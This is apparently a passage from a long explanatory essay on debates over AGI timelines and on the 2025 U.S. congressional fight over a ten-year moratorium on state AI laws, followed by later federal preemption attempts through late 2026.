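
Besiroglu thought computing power could grow tenfold only three or four more times before data centres and their supplies took up a sizeable share of the world's output. Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu perhaps five years sooner. Erdil (2025) noted in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that most people would still call a 20-year forecast aggressive.

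Hastings-Woodhouse drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same limit. Her essay cites an estimate that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Spending can't keep growing at that rate for much longer, so if AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, it becomes less likely each year after that. The two sides roughly agree about the chips but disagree about how many abilities are still missing, and nobody has a reliable way to count them.

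### Is automating AI research enough?

The missing abilities would not matter for long if AI could do AI research well. Hastings-Woodhouse thought the other arguments for long timelines mostly depended on whether it could. For example, abstract reasoning is easier for computers than moving around a room, but improving an algorithm does not require a robot that can assemble furniture. Once AI research was automated, AI could work out how to build such a robot.

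Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research takes more than reasoning. It lists 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judges that just six require only language, logic or mathematics. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon take over medicine, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will soon take over AI research, which people do mostly on computers.

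Epoch's other argument is that researchers also need computing power for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can achieve. Epoch has no good estimate for AI research but cites 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Suppose that figure applied, and that researchers (*R*) and computing power (*C*) mattered equally. With both starting at 1, the pace of research would be

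(½*R*^−0.43 + ½*C*^−0.43)^−2.33.

With *C* fixed at 1, ten times as many researchers would make research 2.4 times as fast, and a hundred times as many, 3.7 times as fast. Even an unlimited number could not make it much more than five times as fast. In AI 2027's takeoff model, the multiplier reaches 2,000. The fivefold ceiling applies only if the elasticity is below 1, and nobody has measured the elasticity.

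Hastings-Woodhouse also credited Epoch researchers with an argument from history. Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus in the 1660s and 1670s, and Darwin and Wallace described natural selection in 1858. Perhaps discoveries come when a society has reached the right questions, in which case a data centre full of geniuses might have little to work on. But these cases show only that more than one person could make the discovery at that moment, not whether much cleverer people could have made it a century earlier.

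She answered that human history is a poor guide to minds far beyond ours, and that a shortage of chips would not cause much delay because companies are building data centres anyway. Her point about history is reasonable for superintelligence, but research has to speed up before superintelligence exists. At that stage the automated researchers would be only about as good as people, so history is a better guide to what they could do.

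So far the evidence fits either view. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with research. That speedup is well below a ceiling of five times. A month earlier, Epoch AI had said that AI could not yet automate AI research.

### How quickly powerful AI would change the world

Jeffrey Ding argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy* that even if a company had its data centre full of geniuses, the slow part, the spread (or diffusion) of AI through the economy, would only then begin. He compared AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that almost all industries can use, but only after changing how they work. Electricity took decades to spread.

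Ding thinks people misremember earlier industrial revolutions as contests between geniuses. France had great inventors too, but Britain had more people with ordinary mechanical skills, many of them trained in night classes. Later the United States sent its best chemists to Germany for their doctorates and still pulled ahead, because it had so many mechanical engineers who could apply new methods across its factories.

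He used the same distinction to measure China. His indicators of innovation include the average research budget of a country's top three companies and the standing of its top three research universities. For diffusion, he looked at how many businesses use computers and cloud services, and how well companies and researchers share ideas. China ranked much higher on innovation than on diffusion, a gap he calls its "diffusion deficit". He attributed this partly to China's lower income and partly to state control. Some technologies, such as mobile payments, have still spread very quickly there. He also pointed out that Western analysts had once overrated the Soviet Union by looking only at its inventions. If he is right, a Chinese lab could match the best American model and China could still gain less from it than the United States.

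Docker objected that a new model can reach millions of users at once, whereas electricity needed power lines. Ding agreed that this should make AI spread faster, but expected its spread to depend on new hardware as well, such as chips that can run large models on phones. He also cited research on rich countries that found new technologies now reach the leading firms of other countries sooner, but take longer to spread from those firms to the rest of the economy.

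Ding's argument works less well against the scenario in AI 2027, where one company uses AI to improve AI and hardly needs anyone else to adopt it. Here he relies more on how hard it is to act on the physical world. In the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the software was a minor part of the cost. The attackers also had to build a replica of the centrifuge site and find someone to carry the program into a system with no internet connection. A superintelligence might find such people easily, but it would still need them at first.

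In the Future of Life Institute's *Preparing for an AI Economy (with Daniel Susskind)*, Susskind explained why economists and AI researchers often talk past each other. Economists used to think that machines could do only routine tasks, because a programmer had to write down the rules. They were slow to see that a machine could learn to diagnose disease from examples without anyone explaining how doctors do it. AI researchers noticed the jobs machines take over but overlooked the ones machines make more valuable. Cash machines took over the main task of American bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose because banks grew and tellers moved on to selling other services.

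Susskind also expects a delay before AI shows up in productivity figures. The major textile machines date from around 1780, but their effects took decades to appear in the statistics. So an economist who is wrong about what AI can do could still be right that its economic effects will come slowly.

Ding told the Future of Life Institute that computers seemed to be everywhere for years before their effect showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came only after firms had changed how they worked and people had learned new skills. AI may spread faster, since Epoch AI reports that its price is falling thirteenfold a year, faster than the price of any other transformative technology. But firms would still have to reorganise and train their staff, however low the price. Slow adoption can also limit AI's effect on the economy without slowing the growth of its abilities.

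### Copied forecasts and false alarms

Docker had heard so many guests shorten their timelines that he began to distrust the trend and wanted to be contrarian. If forecasters move their dates because other forecasters have, ten people agreeing on 2030 may be little better evidence than one person's opinion.

Hastings-Woodhouse agreed that this was happening to some extent and suggested checking whether the forecasts had a common source. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus and employees of AI companies probably read many of the same things. But academic researchers had shortened their timelines too. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, machine learning researchers expected AGI in about 2060, and a year later they expected it in 2047. She doubted that they were copying people in AI safety, since some researchers at the field's big conferences reportedly don't know what "AGI"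 stands for. She would add only a little time to her own estimate to allow for copying.

The survey is good evidence against simple copying, but it does not make the forecasts independent. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and everyone saw it. Changing one's mind after seeing a new product is sensible, but if people read too much into how fluently ChatGPT wrote, they would all have made the same mistake.

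Her other worry was that if the forecast dates pass without anything dramatic happening, people may ignore later warnings that are correct. Critics already accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf. She thought this mostly unfair, because she had looked hard for specific predictions of disaster that had failed and found very few. But so many forecasts now fall within a few years of each other that the accusation will be much fairer if nothing dramatic has happened in five or ten years. AI 2027 is especially exposed because of the year in its title, even though its authors' median forecasts were later.

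Docker added that earlier safety researchers would have been surprised to see models so good at mathematics and programming without serious dangers having appeared. Hastings-Woodhouse took this as slight evidence that AI may be easier to keep safe than she fears, and said anyone surprised by this should admit it. She wanted forecasters to stress their uncertainty and spend more time planning for AGI to arrive within five years. She thought it less useful to argue over whether it will come in 2027 or 2029, because the preparations would be much the same.

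## The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025, while forecasters argued over whether AGI would arrive by 2030, Congress debated whether to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws until 2035. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. Congress often preempts state law by setting a national standard, so that companies follow one federal rule instead of fifty state ones. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their rules without replacing them with federal ones. It also differed from the pause on AI development that FLI had asked for in 2023, because companies could have kept developing AI with fewer laws to follow.

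### What the House text covered

The moratorium was a short passage in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. Section 43201 would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems with AI. The section would also have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws.

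The last of those terms was broad enough to include credit scores. It covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Senator Maria Cantwell warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the same wording in the Senate version could stop states from overseeing insurance algorithms and the models behind electricity rates.

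The House text had two exemptions. States could enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce a law that met all of these conditions:

- Its main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to make AI easier to adopt.
- It put no substantive requirement on AI, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable systems without AI in the same way.
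- Any fee it charged was reasonable and no higher for AI than for comparable systems.

Because the drafters joined these conditions with "and", a law that treated AI the same as everything else still did not meet them unless its main purpose was to help AI spread.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the simplest example of a law that a state could not have enforced under the moratorium. It required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The act regulated AI directly, its penalties were civil, and its main purpose was clearly not to promote AI.

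Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects artists' voices from AI imitation. Under the moratorium, Tennessee could have kept enforcing any part of the act that carries a criminal penalty. But artists have to sue in civil court for damages, and the moratorium would probably have blocked that part of the act because its purpose is to restrict a use of AI. Tennessee might have argued that a musician's private lawsuit is not enforcement by the state, a question the moratorium's text left open.

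An ordinary fraud statute applies whether the swindler uses a cloned voice or a letter. The criminal exemption would have let prosecutors keep using it. Civil cases are less clear, such as a state attorney general suing a company for refunds over its chatbot's false claims. A court could well have decided that a fraud law regulates lying, not AI, and so fell outside the ban. Otherwise, the exemption for general laws would not have protected the suit, because fraud laws are not meant to promote AI.

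### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The bill was a large tax and spending package, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium.

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority. They held 53 of the 100 seats, and most other bills need 60 votes to get past opponents' delaying tactics. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that does not affect the budget, or affects it only incidentally. The parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure, gives an opinion on the objection, and overriding a successful one takes 60 votes. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought a ban on state laws by itself was unlikely to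 survive an objection.

On 5 June Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, got round the problem by making the ban a condition for states to receive federal broadband money. That made it a rule about federal spending, and the parliamentarian accepted it, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025). The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access. On 25 June the committee revised the text again, calling the ban a "temporary pause" and tying it more closely to a new $500 million for AI infrastructure.

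Cruz and Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz's side called the pause voluntary in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, because a state that turned down its share of the $500 million could regulate AI as it liked. Cantwell replied that the wording applied to the whole $42.45 billion. She gave the example of Utah, which requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. By her reading, Utah would have had to promise not to enforce that law before it could pass its $317 million on to internet providers.

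Either reading was awkward for Cruz. The text set aside $25 million for negotiating bulk contracts, which left an average of $9.5 million for each state. A large state could easily have refused that and kept its AI laws, so the country would still have had conflicting rules. If Cantwell was right, few states could have afforded to refuse, so the pause would not really have been voluntary.

### The five-year deal and the vote

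Several Republicans disliked both versions. On 25 June Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky signed a letter asking the Senate's leader to remove the provision. Axios (2025) calculated that removing it would take four Republican votes if every Democrat voted for removal. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the governor of Texas, Cruz's own state, had just signed an AI law that would probably put the state's share of the money at risk.

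Blackburn was worried about the moratorium's effect on the ELVIS Act and on laws protecting children online. At the end of June she and Cruz announced a compromise, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. It cut the pause to five years and listed kinds of general law that states could keep enforcing, including laws on deceptive practices, child safety online and the use of a person's voice or likeness. A general law no longer also had to promote AI to be exempt, so an ordinary fraud statute would have been fairly safe.

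But these laws were exempt only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) objected that many laws against harm from AI necessarily burden AI. Tennessee would have had to argue in court about what "undue" meant, and Colorado still could not have enforced its AI Act if it took the money. The compromise also dropped the House's exemption for criminal penalties.

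The new text partly addressed Cantwell's objection about broadband, because it withheld only the new money from states that refused the pause. But a state that took some of the new money and later broke the terms could lose "grant funds", a term the drafters did not limit to the new $500 million.

Opponents had reason to doubt that a five-year moratorium would end after five years. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then repeatedly extended it and made it permanent in 2016.

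Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of 30 June. She told MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, that it could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Cantwell proposed an amendment to strike the whole section. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July (vote 363 in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the provision. The Senate then passed the budget bill without it, with Vice President JD Vance breaking a tie.

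### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

Cruz himself voted to strike the provision, as Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported. After Blackburn left the deal, the provision was probably going to lose, so its remaining supporters had little to gain by voting for it. Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues would rather not vote on the matter at all, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. He also said that President Trump had supported the five-year version. A vote might have been very close a week earlier, when three Republicans openly opposed the provision and four were needed to defeat it.

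Many of those who opposed the moratorium did not oppose preemption in general. Axios (2025) reported after the vote that some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI laws or feared for their states' internet grants. Blackburn, the senator who led the revolt, said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the result partly because it left room for a national framework on AI.

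### The case for the moratorium and the replies

Supporters argued that without a moratorium, companies would have to follow a patchwork of conflicting state laws. The National Association of Manufacturers made this argument in a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. By late June 2025, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted more than 75 AI measures that year.

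The number of laws doesn't prove that they conflict, though. PolitiFact found that most AI laws already in force concerned particular uses, such as health care, elections, employment and the government's own work. Wisconsin's rule on labelling AI content in political advertisements doesn't conflict with another state's rule on hospitals. The patchwork argument is stronger for laws about the models themselves, because a developer sells the same model everywhere.

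Even there, the usual remedy is a federal rule, and the moratorium did not include one. This objection came from the right as well as the left. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained of "no federal safeguards to replace them" in a statement reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned that the definitions were so broad that the regulatory vacuum would extend well beyond AI.

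Cruz also argued that AI has a national market, so no single state should set the rules for everyone. This argument has some merit, because if companies find it cheapest to follow the strictest large state's laws everywhere, people in Texas live under rules made by legislators they can't vote out. But the ban would also have covered laws whose effects stay mostly inside one state.

Opponents responded by appealing to states' rights. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) reported that about 260 state lawmakers from both parties wrote to Congress on 3 June, saying the moratorium would cut short debate in the states. Forty state attorneys general said it would stop them from protecting consumers. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders organised a letter from a majority of Republican governors, which was probably harder for Republican senators to ignore than the other objections.

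The third argument was competition with China. Cruz's committee said the United States was at serious risk of losing its lead unless Congress acted soon. Sanders agreed that the country had to win but said it would not do so by sacrificing its people's health and safety. Neither estimated how much state laws were slowing AI down. Most of those laws apply to organisations that use AI, so they matter more if the contest depends on how widely a country adopts the technology, as Jeffrey Ding argues, than if it depends on which laboratory builds the best model.

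Concern about child safety seems to have been the main reason the compromise failed. Bereaved parents asked senators to remove the provision, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, and Blackburn cited protecting children as a reason for abandoning the deal.

### Amodei on ten years

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected mainly to the length of the ban. In a June 2025 *New York Times* article quoted by Quartz, he called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that in ten years "all bets are off". Without a federal plan, the ban would leave the country with neither state nor national rules. He wanted Congress and the White House to require AI companies to be open about emerging risks, similar to what Daniel Kokotajlo proposed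 on the podcast.

The ban would have lasted until mid-2035. AI 2027 has superintelligence arriving more than seven years earlier, and even Eli Lifland's more cautious median for AGI was 2035. Someone who takes either forecast seriously would not want to give up a means of responding for that long. Congress could have repealed the ban early, but that would have required a new law when events might be moving very fast.

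Short timelines can also support a moratorium, though only a short one. Someone who expects the contest with China to be over in two years might want no state rules until then. Cruz justified the ten years differently, saying they matched the period for spending the money.

Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* questioned Amodei's motives, arguing that regulation would protect an established company like Anthropic from competitors. New rules often cost small firms more than large ones, so this is a good reason to look closely at the disclosure law he wanted, but it does not answer his point about timing. In June 2026, Amodei went further and said the government should be able to block models that outside testing shows to be unacceptably risky, according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*.

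### FLI's campaign

FLI fought the moratorium with a video advertisement, press interviews and its newsletter. Jason Van Beek, its head of government affairs, told the *Washington Post* that a nail salon in Washington would have more rules to follow than the AI companies. This was an exaggeration, because federal law and state criminal law would still have applied to those companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025) also described the House provision as a ban on passing state AI laws, when it banned only enforcing them. After the vote, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, called the moratorium a "Big Tech power grab" and took the result as proof of massive bipartisan opposition to letting AI companies run amok.

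State laws could not give FLI what it wants most, because no single state could impose the limits on computing power in *Keep the Future Human* on the whole country. Few of the laws at risk concerned AGI. But Congress had passed nothing comparable, so state legislatures were the only ones in the country making many rules for AI, and they could have regulated more dangerous systems later.

### Preemption after the vote

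In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in early December for lack of support. President Trump then signed an executive order, and most later attempts also came from the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes most of the measures below.

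| Date | Measure | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some broadband money |
| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Persuade Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft House bill | Preempt state laws on AI development for three years |
| 1 July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Establish that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation |
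| 19 November 2026 | New outline of the FRONTIER Act | Override state laws weaker than the federal one and keep stronger ones |

The executive order revived Cruz's idea of using broadband money as leverage. States with "onerous" AI laws lose access to BEAD money for purposes other than building networks. The order also created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, replied that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order alone cannot do this, but lawsuits and lost grants can still pressure a state.

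The Federal Trade Commission argues that a federal scheme can override a state law that conflicts with it, even if Congress never said it would. EPIC says the commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court had ruled on the commission's theory by late November 2026.

Colorado changed its AI Act before any court ruled on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the act. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but legislators had already postponed the original act in 2025, so they had doubts of their own.

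In Congress, the main proposals have become much narrower than the moratorium. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft, which paired its three-year preemption with a federal framework. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) noted that the plan covered only laws on developing AI, so states could still have regulated how people use AI.

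The pair's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules for businesses that use AI. These limits would have saved most of what Blackburn wanted to protect in 2025. But people worried about AGI care most about those three areas, so the strength of the federal rules would be crucial.

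Trahan's outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum, an approach called floor preemption. States could add stronger protections, which would answer the main objection to the moratorium but bring back some of the patchwork of state laws. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law that requires more audits but less disclosure than the federal rules counts as stronger.

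Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differences between state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI laws in general.
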